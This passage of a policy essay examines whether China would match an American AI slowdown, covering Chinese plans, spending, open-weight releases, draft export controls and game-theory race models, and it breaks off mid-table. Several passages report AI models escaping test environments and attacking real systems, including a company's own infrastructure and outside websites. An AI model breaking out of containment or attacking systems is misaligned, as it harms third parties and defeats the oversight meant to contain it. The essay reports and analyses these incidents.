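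Some concerns in official statements have later appeared in policy. Framework 2.0 emphasised the loss of control in September 2025. By the following May, a government policy had named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, and the government has since begun to draft the mandatory standard. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance about models that escape test environments and attack real systems. The government's frameworks feed into national standards, which feed into rules for particular industries, so Framework 3.0 may be a fair guide to the next Chinese rules. Those rules will probably deal with how companies test and deploy AI, the framework's main subject.

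Beijing's emphasis on safety has also changed with its circumstances. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that the balance between control and growth has shifted in cycles since 2017, depending on how strong China thinks its technology and economy are. If that pattern holds, today's statements are a poor guide to how China would respond to an American slowdown, because the slowdown would change how far behind Beijing thinks it is.

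## Whether China is racing for the same prize

China's plans and budgets are a better guide to its aims than its officials' replies to Amodei, because they commit people and money. In the usual American account, both countries are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at most mental tasks, and then superintelligence, which would far surpass them. The first country to get there would gain a lasting advantage. If China wants that prize, Beijing could see an American slowdown as a chance to get ahead. If it wants something else, matching a slowdown would mean holding back Chinese companies rather than giving up a national goal.

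### What the plans aim at

American alarm dates from 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the plan set a goal for China to become a world leader in AI by 2030. But a country can lead in AI without building AGI first. Chan told the House committee in April that Chinese policymakers' goal is "not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to improve manufacturing, health care, education and government services.

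The AI Plus initiative, which the State Council launched in 2025, fits that description. Its main targets are for AI use. OhmyNews' *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국* reports that smart devices and AI agents are supposed to reach 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the text. VandeHei (2026) writes in *Inside China's mind on AI* that officials also have a political motive, because they want AI throughout the economy in forms they can monitor and steer.

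China's current Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, mentions AGI only as something to "explore", but it calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American chip controls. Chan compares the chip effort to the Manhattan Project. Nobody has found a comparable Chinese project for AGI. The Chinese term for AGI is also less dramatic than the English one, because it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

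Beijing cares about more than applications. At a press conference in early December, the industry ministry said that over 30% of large industrial companies now use AI, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The ministry also promised to support work on fundamental algorithms, brain-inspired AI and world models, which learn how their surroundings behave.

We also can't tell from the plans what China would want if it had more chips. Chan attributes the focus on efficiency and adoption partly to policy and partly to shortages of compute and capital. A country that can't win a race to AGI has good reason to compete on adoption instead, and might reconsider if the leader stopped. Even a government that badly wanted AGI but didn't expect it until 2040 would probably build chip factories first and spread today's AI through industry in the meantime, much as China is doing.

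### The case that the race is an American story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies frontier AI risk, has made the fullest case against the usual view that China is racing to AGI. He and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They said that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted AGI was imminent, and that China's top leaders had not made it a national priority. They saw the real race as one between American companies.

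His chapter "The most dangerous fiction" goes further, concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung 2026). Transformer gives examples of how people have used the story. In 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of a California safety-testing bill warned that it would let China take the lead.

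These examples show that people had a motive to exaggerate, but their claims could still be true. The stronger evidence against those claims is the lack of any visible Chinese project on the scale they imply. Transformer's article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues rely on his work, so the agreement among the writers who make this case is weaker evidence than it seems. Chan is more independent because he works from the Chinese plans, and he reaches a similar view of the government, though not of every company.

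The American government hasn't always aimed to reach AGI first either. David Sacks, while he was Trump's AI adviser, defined winning as getting the world to run on American technology, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed talk of imminent AGI as a distraction. Those views are closer to China's AI Plus plan than to a race for superintelligence. They also lead to a different objection to a slowdown, which Qian describes and disputes. The objection is that America's advantage is at the frontier and China's is in areas such as putting AI to use, so America shouldn't give up its only advantage. But a limit on training new models wouldn't stop American companies from selling the ones they have, and might even lead them to put more effort into it.

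### What the companies want

Several Chinese companies talk about AGI, and DeepSeek and Z.ai have named it as their aim. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, told the company's annual conference that AGI "now appears to be a certainty" and is only a step towards superintelligence. ChinaTalk's *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* (2025) calls this the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence. Wu's roadmap runs from general intelligence through systems that act on their own to systems that improve themselves, according to TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025). He promised that Alibaba would spend more than the 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) it had already committed over three years.

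If Altman's warnings can be discounted as salesmanship, so can Wu's speech. Wu sells cloud computing, and in that speech he predicted that only five or six cloud platforms would dominate the world. But other companies have since started talking about self-improvement too. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The post also suggests that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. That could make them less worried about losing control of AI, and less tempted to risk everything to reach superintelligence first.

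Chinese researchers also disagree with Silicon Valley, and with each other, about how to reach AGI. Most American laboratories expect to get there largely by training bigger language models. Andrew Yao and Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, think true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. If the Chinese government sided with them, a Chinese race to AGI would involve many robots, and American limits on training language models would affect it less.

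The Communist Party may be starting to take superintelligence seriously too. On 16 November its theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals of its own in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. If the party believes this, it has a reason to avoid the race, but the power that superintelligence might bring is also a reason to compete.

### Spending

Chinese companies spend far less than American ones. The estimates in the table's first row come from *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a trading-news article that cites Goldman Sachs. The figures in the second row come from Chan's testimony.

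| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by the largest technology companies, 2026 | about $102 billion (Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance) | about $764 billion (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle) |
| One company's plans or spending | Alibaba: over $53 billion in three years | Microsoft: about $80 billion in 2025 alone |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $12.4 billion | $285.9 billion |

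In the first row, the American companies have a 7.5-fold advantage in spending, close to the roughly sevenfold American advantage in compute. Chinese spending is growing slightly faster, at just over 80% a year against 76%, but at those rates the ratio would shrink by only about 2% a year.

Newer figures suggest that the Chinese total is too low. OhmyNews reports that ByteDance is raising its capital spending to as much as $70 billion, and that Tencent spent 52.8 billion yuan in the second quarter, 176% more than a year earlier. Four such quarters would come to about $31 billion. Together with a third of Alibaba's three-year plan, the two companies' spending would total roughly $120 billion before counting Baidu, a little under a sixth of the American figure. This assumes that ByteDance spends the full $70 billion within a year, but OhmyNews does not specify the period.

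State money is harder to count. Chan mentions a new $138 billion national venture capital fund, which has robots and other physical AI as a key target. The state-owned Bank of China has announced a trillion yuan (about $150 billion) in financing for the AI industry. Both programmes run for years and cover much more than frontier models. Even if Beijing spent the whole venture fund on data centres in a single year, the Chinese total in the table would rise only to $240 billion, less than a third of the American total.

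Much of the companies' spending also goes on serving users. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao handled 63 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2025 and 180 trillion by June 2026. Growth like that requires many more chips, whether or not a company hopes to build AGI. The same is true of American companies, so capital spending is better evidence of what each country could do than of what it is trying to do.

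### The military programme

China's armed forces have their own reasons to want better AI. Chan says that military and security agencies have long sought to use it for both attack and defence. In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, Michael O'Hanlon expects militaries to use AI soon for intelligence, managing battles and coordinating swarms of robots. These uses depend on good sensors, weapons and data at least as much as on the strongest general model, so an army can pursue them even if its country's best model is six months behind.

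Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, argued in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* in 2025 that the companies building China's most advanced models were civilian and had "little or no links" to the military. He offered little evidence for this claim, and outsiders would struggle to check it. Hacking is the most likely exception to this separation, because a stronger general model is also better at hacking. If Chinese security agencies conclude that they need a model like Mythos, they will want Chinese companies near the frontier whatever the economic planners think. Chen Yixin's warnings about American models suggest that the agencies are at least considering whether they need one.

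### What China would do if America slowed

If the Chinese government wants only widespread adoption of AI, it would be largely indifferent to an American slowdown. Its adoption targets would stay the same, and officials would have no reason to order larger training runs. China could accept a limit on the biggest runs without giving up much, though it would still want something in return for enforcing the limit on its companies. But the government's indifference wouldn't stop those companies from improving their models to win customers.

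A second possibility is that China keeps pursuing AGI steadily. Ryan Hass, in the same Brookings collection as O'Hanlon, writes that China will not "passively accept" second place and expects laboratories in both countries to advance towards AGI in parallel. On this view, if American companies stopped, Chinese companies would keep going as fast as their chips and money allowed. They would catch up in perhaps nine months, by the earlier estimate, and then advance more slowly than the Americans would have done.

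China might also race if its leaders came to believe that superintelligence was close and decisive. Rendall and colleagues think China isn't set on racing now but could feel compelled to if the American view takes hold. Triolo feared that Beijing might even act against Taiwan if it thought American companies were nearing AGI. Both warnings concern a fast-moving America. A slowdown would ease Beijing's fear but would also give China its first real chance of winning.

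The quickest way for China to speed up would be to pool its chips. If the largest Chinese developer controlled a fifth of the country's compute and the state gave it the rest, its compute would grow fivefold. At a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, that increase would otherwise take about 21 months. The true gain would be smaller, because the chips are in different data centres, come from different makers and already serve customers. Pooling would also disrupt the adoption that AI Plus is meant to achieve.

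Steady pursuit fits the present evidence best. It accounts for the companies' ambitions and rising budgets as well as the lack of a state project. It is also enough to make the weaker form of the third premise true, which is that Chinese companies keep improving their models.

### Signs of a sprint

Outsiders could look for several signs that Beijing had changed course.

| Sign | Evidence so far | Other possible explanation |
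|---|---|---|
| A state-led AGI project with its own budget | None known; the closest parallel is the chip programme | Industry needs chips too |
| Pooled compute | No concerted move; policy aims to supply small companies as well as large ones | A chip shortage could force companies to share |
| Secrecy about top models | Companies still publish many of their best models | A company may keep a model private to earn more from it |
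| Limits on researchers' travel | Officials have told AI leaders to avoid visiting the United States | Fear of arrest or of losing staff |
| A rush to import foreign chips | Beijing has held back most H200s | Bargaining over trade |
| AGI as a target in national plans | The Five-Year Plan only promises to "explore" it | Plans often include goals with little money behind them |

Only one of these signs has clearly appeared, the travel advice that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites from a Reuters report. It is weak evidence, because a government might want to protect its experts in any technological rivalry.

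Beijing's treatment of foreign chips is probably the most useful sign of whether it is racing for superintelligence. If the reported stock of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong is real, letting them into the mainland would be the fastest way for Beijing to add compute. Keeping them out protects Huawei's market but leaves China's model developers with less compute, which would make little sense for a government that expected superintelligence to decide its contest with the United States within two years.

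A secret project might show none of these signs at first. But a large one would have to take chips from companies with hundreds of millions of users, who would probably notice slower service or higher prices. Beijing could hide a small project much more easily, though a small project would be unlikely to overtake American companies that had stopped training but kept their chips.

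## Chinese open-weight releases and what they mean for restraint

Most leading Chinese developers publish the weights, or trained parameters, of their best models, which limits what a later Chinese slowdown could achieve. It also means China could show restraint by restricting these releases as well as by slowing development.

DeepSeek published V4 in April 2026 and V4.1 by September. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, along with a technical report and the main software used to train it, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6 in September. In November Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model in the world according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

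### Why companies give models away

Chinese companies began as followers with little reputation abroad. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that openness cost them revenue but won them trust and users around the world. A foreign bank that won't send its data to a server in Hangzhou can run a downloaded model on its own machines. Developers who build products on a model also tend to stay with it. Xinhua reports that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face. Downloads only loosely measure use, because one developer's software may fetch the same model many times. JPMorganChase thinks the spread of Chinese models also gives China influence over technical standards.

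Publishing a model's weights also saves chips. A company that sells access to its model needs computing capacity for every answer, but people who download the model run it on their own hardware. Z.ai also offers its models through American cloud services such as Amazon's, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), so American data centres can serve its customers.

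If chip shortages are an important motive for publishing weights, companies with plenty of capacity should be the first to stop. Alibaba fits this pattern. It runs a large cloud business, designs its own chips and plans 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032. On 16 November it launched Qwen4-Max without publishing the weights, although it had published those of earlier flagships (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). But Alibaba also had security worries and new export rules to consider, so one closed model is only weak evidence that chip capacity matters.

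The state encourages openness too, within limits. In a July speech, Xi said that countries must "encourage open source and openness". Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi turned next to keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance the two.

### The first limits

Shen (2026) reports in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that analysts warned in July that regulation might soon change because GLM-5.2 had come so near the frontier. On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports.

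The draft would ban exports of AI technology that writes and disguises malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It would require a licence to export the weights of any model that meets one of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations of computing to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance, usage or safety.

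ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model met the draft's first test in October, since the largest had used about a fifth of the computing it requires. Four models met the second test. The third could cover many more, because the draft doesn't say whose rankings count.

These tests would cover most of China's strongest models, but the ministry has promised automatic licences for open-source releases. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) describes this as "immediate approval upon filing". Technology that is already public would be exempt, which, ChinaTalk notes, gives companies a reason to release large models before the rules become final.

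Companies must already register before exporting listed technology. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Six days is too short for much of a safety review. On 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the expanded controls as a proposal.

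Safety is only part of the draft's purpose. The draft would restrict the transfer of a Chinese model but would still let foreigners use even a very capable one through a website or app. Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) spoke of preventing the outflow of core technologies, which is as much a commercial aim as a security one.

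Chinese companies have already begun to hold things back. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* describes most of the cases in the table, and Mediasat's *Китайская MiniMax представила ИИ-модель M4, оптимизированную для чипов Huawei, а не Nvidia* (2026) gives the details of MiniMax's M4.

| Model | Launch | What the company held back |
|---|---|---|
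| Z.ai GLM-5.3 | August | Nothing permanently; it reviewed security and warned organisations about weaknesses before publishing the weights |
| Tencent Hy4 | November | Some offensive cyber abilities |
| Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | November | Some offensive cyber abilities |
| Alibaba Qwen4-Max | November | The weights, though it promised smaller versions soon |
| MiniMax M4 | December | Some cyber abilities, and the weights for a few weeks while it and outside testers check safety |

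MiniMax had a strong reason for caution. It says M4 found serious weaknesses in widely used software during development, combined several to escape its test environment, and attacked the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax will offer a version with fuller cyber abilities only to security researchers who meet its requirements, much as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. None of these companies has said it is training its next model more slowly.

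### What a later slowdown could not undo

Copies of Kimi K3 are already on other people's machines, so no government could withdraw it as the White House withdrew two Anthropic models in June. If China agreed to slow down next year, the agreement could cover only future models. Users could keep training the old ones, and Hajdari notes that Chinese safety reviews don't cover changes people make after release.

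Old weights won't put China in the lead, so they affect a slowdown mainly through misuse. In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson. If American companies built a model with a dangerous new hacking ability and then stopped, Chinese companies would, by the earlier estimates, match it after about nine months instead of six. If they still published everything, defenders would have three extra months before anyone could download a model with that ability. Chinese limits on publishing such models could give defenders much longer.

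Open weights also reach governments that would not be party to an agreement between the United States and China. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips, which almost any government and many companies could afford. But few countries outside the agreement could build a better model, so most would still depend on the next Chinese or American release. Indian businesses already face this problem. Shivam (2026) warns in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the draft Chinese rules make their future access to Chinese models uncertain.

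If China and the United States both stopped publishing stronger models, progress elsewhere would probably slow as well. The Chinese draft could weaken that effect, because in it the Commerce Ministry promises easier technology exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The organization's 29 founding members include Russia. An American negotiator would want to know whether a Chinese limit on releases also applied to those members.

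### What outsiders can see

Open releases make part of China's progress easy to check. Testers can run a published model on their own computers without the developer's permission, remove its safeguards and repeat the tests later. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, the model broke out of the test environment, though it did not try to attack other companies' websites. Published technical details also help outsiders estimate how much compute a model took to train.

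China can see less of American AI progress than the United States can see of China's, because the leading American companies are far more secretive. If they slowed down, Beijing would have to judge this from their public releases and statements. That slowdown would be harder to observe than one by Moonshot or DeepSeek.

Even so, open weights show only finished models. A company could publish one model while training a much stronger one, and a gap between releases might mean that it had slowed down or that it had stopped publishing. The new caution about hacking also makes open models a less reliable guide to Chinese progress. Tencent removed some of Hy4's abilities before releasing it, so a test of the public version would understate what Tencent's researchers can build.

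### What a leader can keep

The worst case for an American slowdown is that a Chinese company takes the lead and uses it against the United States. If that company published its weights, American companies could download the leading model the same day, use it and learn from it, even though the United States had lost its lead in building models.

Americans can't count on being able to download a Chinese model that overtakes their own, because Chinese companies may stop releasing open models once they lead. Open releases help a company that is behind attract users, but a leader has more to lose by giving its work away. Alibaba already keeps its best model closed, though it isn't in the lead. The draft's licences would apply to models in the world's top ten, and the government could later make approval less automatic. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing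 is showing that it can cut off the supply of open models if it chooses.

Open weights also reduce what American companies gain from being ahead. Xinhua claims that Kimi K3 matches Claude Fable 5 at coding for a third of the price. If a company expects something close to its newest model to be free within months, it has less to gain from rushing that model out. But a pause also becomes more expensive, because customers who now pay for a better model could move to a free one once it caught up, and the American company would have nothing newer to sell them. A company pausing alone would lose them sooner, to its American competitors. That may be one reason the companies want a slowdown to cover the whole industry.

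### A public good or the main danger

China presents open weights as a public good. Xinhua argues that closed models let a few companies and countries monopolise AI's benefits, while open ones give poorer countries advanced tools at low cost. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the American chip company Nvidia, defends openness on safety grounds. He says outside researchers can inspect open models, find their weaknesses and build defences, and that a world relying on one dominant model would be fragile. Huang has a financial interest in openness because Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, but his argument about inspection is sound.

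The American argument against open weights is about misuse. OpenAI or Anthropic can close the account of a customer who is planning an attack, but Moonshot can't do that to someone running Kimi K3 on their own hardware. Removing material about cyberattacks from the training data helps, but Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that no current method can eliminate the risk.

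The case that Chinese open weights are the main source of AI risk is strong for misuse by criminals and small states, and it will get stronger as open models improve. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that the cyber abilities of models, and soon their biological ones, would reach the point where "it's actually possible to do harm". But it is hard to make that case for AI risk in general. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were OpenAI's, and Anthropic has also admitted that its models attacked outside websites. Publishing weights had nothing to do with those failures.

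American companies also support open models. Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer in August, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, urged Washington to lower barriers to open models. Nvidia is helping developers expand access to them. American rules against Chinese open weights would look self-serving if they did not also apply to Meta.

### Trading release for pace

China could in principle agree not to publish models with dangerous cyber or biological abilities, and the United States could slow its frontier AI development in return. No government seems to have proposed this.

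China might find a limit on open-weight releases easier to accept than a slowdown. Its companies could go on training models. Its government already wants to stop malicious-code technology from leaving the country, and is preparing a licensing system that could enforce the limit. Outsiders could also check much of China's compliance, because weights are published openly. The United States would gain time to prepare defences.

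But American companies would give up progress in this exchange, while Chinese companies would give up only some users and reputation. If Chinese companies kept training at full speed, they could close the gap in private, which would be harder for outsiders to see. American negotiators might also be making concessions to get something China is already starting to do for its own reasons. Sheehan expects each country to act on safety mainly out of self-interest and thinks binding agreements probably can't be reached for now.

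The two governments would also have to agree on which abilities count as dangerous. Finding a software flaw is the first step in both fixing it and exploiting it. The Chinese draft deals with this by banning exports of malicious-code technology and requiring licences for AI that finds flaws. It covers biology less fully. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), it would ban exports of methods for genetically enhancing pathogens, but none of its 23 AI entries targets models that could help someone use those methods.

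Under a fairer agreement, both countries would test their models before publication and withhold the weights of any that crossed an agreed threshold. American companies already keep their most capable hacking models private, so in the United States the agreement would mainly restrict companies like Meta. Both countries could still train at any speed, but an American slowdown would be more useful, because Chinese companies could no longer publish models with the dangerous abilities that American companies had paused to prepare for.

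## When American restraint would change a rival's best move

The fourth premise is that American restraint would not change what China does. Whether that is true depends on what each government stands to gain or lose. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, gives a way to work this out. Researchers have built several models of an AI race between two states. They label the race differently, but they mostly agree on what determines whether a rival would match a slowdown.

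### The same choice in two games

Suppose the United States and China each choose once between restraint and racing. The first number in each table cell is the American payoff and the second is China's.

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **US races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If China restrains itself, the United States gets 7 by racing and 6 by restraining itself. If China races, the United States gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraining itself. So both race and get 5, although both would prefer the 6 from mutual restraint. If the United States restrained itself anyway, China's best reply would be to race, even if it sincerely wished that both countries would slow down.

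Trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt:

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Here, racing against a restrained rival yields only 5, so China's best reply to American restraint is to show restraint too. If America races, China's best reply is still to race, which yields 3 rather than 1. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both Nash equilibria, stable outcomes in which neither side can gain by changing only its own choice.

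The fourth premise is true in the prisoner's dilemma but false in the trust dilemma if China can see American restraint before it chooses. If both must choose without seeing the other's choice, each needs some confidence that the other will restrain itself. If the United States thinks China will restrain itself with probability q, restraint is worth 6q + (1 − q) and racing is worth 5q + 3(1 − q), so restraint is better only if q is above two-thirds. A government that saw only a 50% chance of its rival's restraint would therefore race, even if it had no wish to exploit that rival.

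### From a race to the bottom to a trust dilemma

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each decides how much to spend on safety. Spending more on safety slows a team down. Teams skimp on safety to win, and they skimp more when they dislike the thought of a rival winning or know a lot about each other's progress. But in this model, disaster can never be worse for a team than losing to a rival it hates, so a team about to lose to such a rival has little to fear from taking risks.

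Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions behind racing to superintelligence are also reasons to fear the race. The case for racing assumes that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. If so, a nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent might attack the leader's data centres before the project was finished. A system able to defeat the strongest armies would also be a mortal threat if its developers lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to overthrow their own government.

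They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma because it is so dangerous. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which must be a slip, since restraint would then be the best choice whatever the rival did.) Restraint is therefore the better choice for a government that sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will hold back.

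The 11% threshold depends heavily on how dangerous it is to win the race. Katzke and Futerman say their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint, and mutual restraint does remain a stable outcome in that case. But if racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a government would need to be 50% sure its rival would hold back.

Another of their examples shows how a government that knows the danger can still race. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares only about survival would build, but it would hold back if it thought the chance of China building was below 10%.

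Their argument also depends on governments being well informed. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence. Such dismissal would make a preventive attack less likely, but it would also remove much of the fear that makes restraint attractive.

### What turns one game into the other

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) show that the same race can be either game, despite their title. In their model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The model assumes that one of them will build AGI first and get a payoff A, while the other gets a smaller payoff B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first.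 If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, war or loss of control.

A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of being first, and loses c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and a trust dilemma (which the paper calls a coordination game) if c is larger. The two tables above use the paper's formula with A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so the gain from racing alone is 2. They differ only in c, which is 1 in the first table and 3 in the second.

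With the same payoffs, each side in a trust dilemma needs a minimum level of confidence that the other will show restraint. That level is the gain from racing divided by c, or about 67% when c is 3 and 20% when c is 10. Greater danger therefore makes a rival more likely to match restraint, both because it can turn the game into a trust dilemma and because it then lowers the confidence each side needs.

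In this model, if one country accelerates, both face the full danger. If China is already racing, the United States avoids no danger by holding back, so its best reply is always to race. Abraham and colleagues list the assumption that one racer creates all the danger among those to relax. One side might have good reason to slow down alone if a second racer added to the danger, or if a careful country could win and prevent the disaster.

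They also let the game run over many rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each. Suppose both countries promise to keep the baseline pace, and both will race for good if either breaks the promise. With the payoffs of the first table, and nothing to earn before AGI arrives, keeping the promise is worth 6. Breaking it is worth 7 if AGI arrives before the other side reacts, and 5 if it arrives later, when both are racing. Mutual restraint can therefore hold even in a prisoner's dilemma, as long as AGI has less than a 50% chance of arriving in the first round of cheating.

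A round in this game is the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond, which is also central to Gan's model of an agreement. The promise is harder to keep if faster development earns more money along the way, as it probably does for companies that sell access to their newest models. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper (Root, 2026), finds that dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or misalignment, could also create conditions for cooperation.

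*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, calculates how likely disaster must be for the race to become a trust dilemma, in which each side does best to hold back if the other does. Each side gets 0 if nobody builds superintelligence. If disaster is k times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a trust dilemma when the chance of disaster is above 1/(1 + k). That threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

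The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because a country can't lose if its rival has stopped. The post presents this as an answer to people who fear a Chinese victory. But the worse a government thinks losing would be, the surer it must be that its rival will stop for stopping to be its own best move. Suppose there is a 15% chance of disaster, and disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, the government must be 63% sure that its rival will stop. If losing is five times as bad as that, it must be 84% sure.

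The post also notes that if the benefit of winning exceeds the harm of losing, and disaster is unlikely enough, both sides may prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. Trust and verification would not produce a slowdown in that case, because neither side would want one.

### How much winning is worth

The gain from racing depends on how much better it is to come first than second. Bessent's warnings about a Chinese victory imply that the difference is as large as it could be. The difference is much smaller if the goal is to spread American technology, as it is for Sacks, because the runner-up in a market keeps some customers.

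In their 2025 paper *Against Racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum questioned whether winning the race would be decisive, partly because espionage could make any lead short-lived. In work with Rendall and others, they also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that a nuclear power could protect its deterrent with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others fear that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers or build a leak-proof missile defence. Nobody can test these claims yet.

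If the doubters are right, the race may never have been a prisoner's dilemma. In the first table, the winner gets 8 more than the loser. If that difference were less than 4, the game would be a trust dilemma, even with the same danger. But a less decisive superintelligence would also weaken part of Katzke and Futerman's case, since a rival would have less reason to start a war over it and an uncontrolled system might do less harm.

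### Four worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, combine these considerations in one model and let one country start ahead. It has four main variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage, with 0 meaning that the two are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win pays 1, and watching the rival win safely pays 1 − W.
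- The cost of lost control, C, is how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be for both countries, compared with the value of a safe win.
- The uncertainty, σ, determines how reliably the stronger side wins.

Each country either pauses or races. Racing has a safety level, s, of 0.85, which means a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racer wins. Pausing has a safety level of 1, so it carries no such risk, but it gives up 0.15 of capability relative to a racer. If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

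Whether a country should pause depends on what its rival does. Let r be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let β = (1 − s)/σ. A country does better to pause if C is above

- W(1 − e^(−β))r / (1 − s) − 1, when the rival pauses
- sW(e^β − 1)r / (1 − s) − 1, when the rival races.

Applying both formulas to both countries gives four thresholds. With W = 1, σ = 0.2 and a gap of 0.2, the leader has a 73% chance of winning if both race or both pause. The leader should pause at any C if the laggard pauses, but only at a C above 0.70 if the laggard races. The laggard should pause only at a C above 1.57 if the leader pauses, and above 3.63 if the leader races.

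Roussel and colleagues sort the possible results into four "worlds". In Preemption, both countries race. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. In Trust, it is stable for both to pause or for both to race, as in the trust dilemma. In Safe Harmony, both pause. At a gap of 0.2, the world is Preemption when C is below 0.70, Subversion when C is between 0.70 and 1.57, and Safe Harmony when C is above 1.57.

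With W = 1, a safe loss to the rival is worth 0, so C = 1 means that losing control is as far below losing to the rival as winning is above it. The table gives the expected payoffs for C = 1 and C = 2 from the model's formula.

| Leader | Laggard | Payoffs if C = 1 (leader, laggard) | Payoffs if C = 2 (leader, laggard) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
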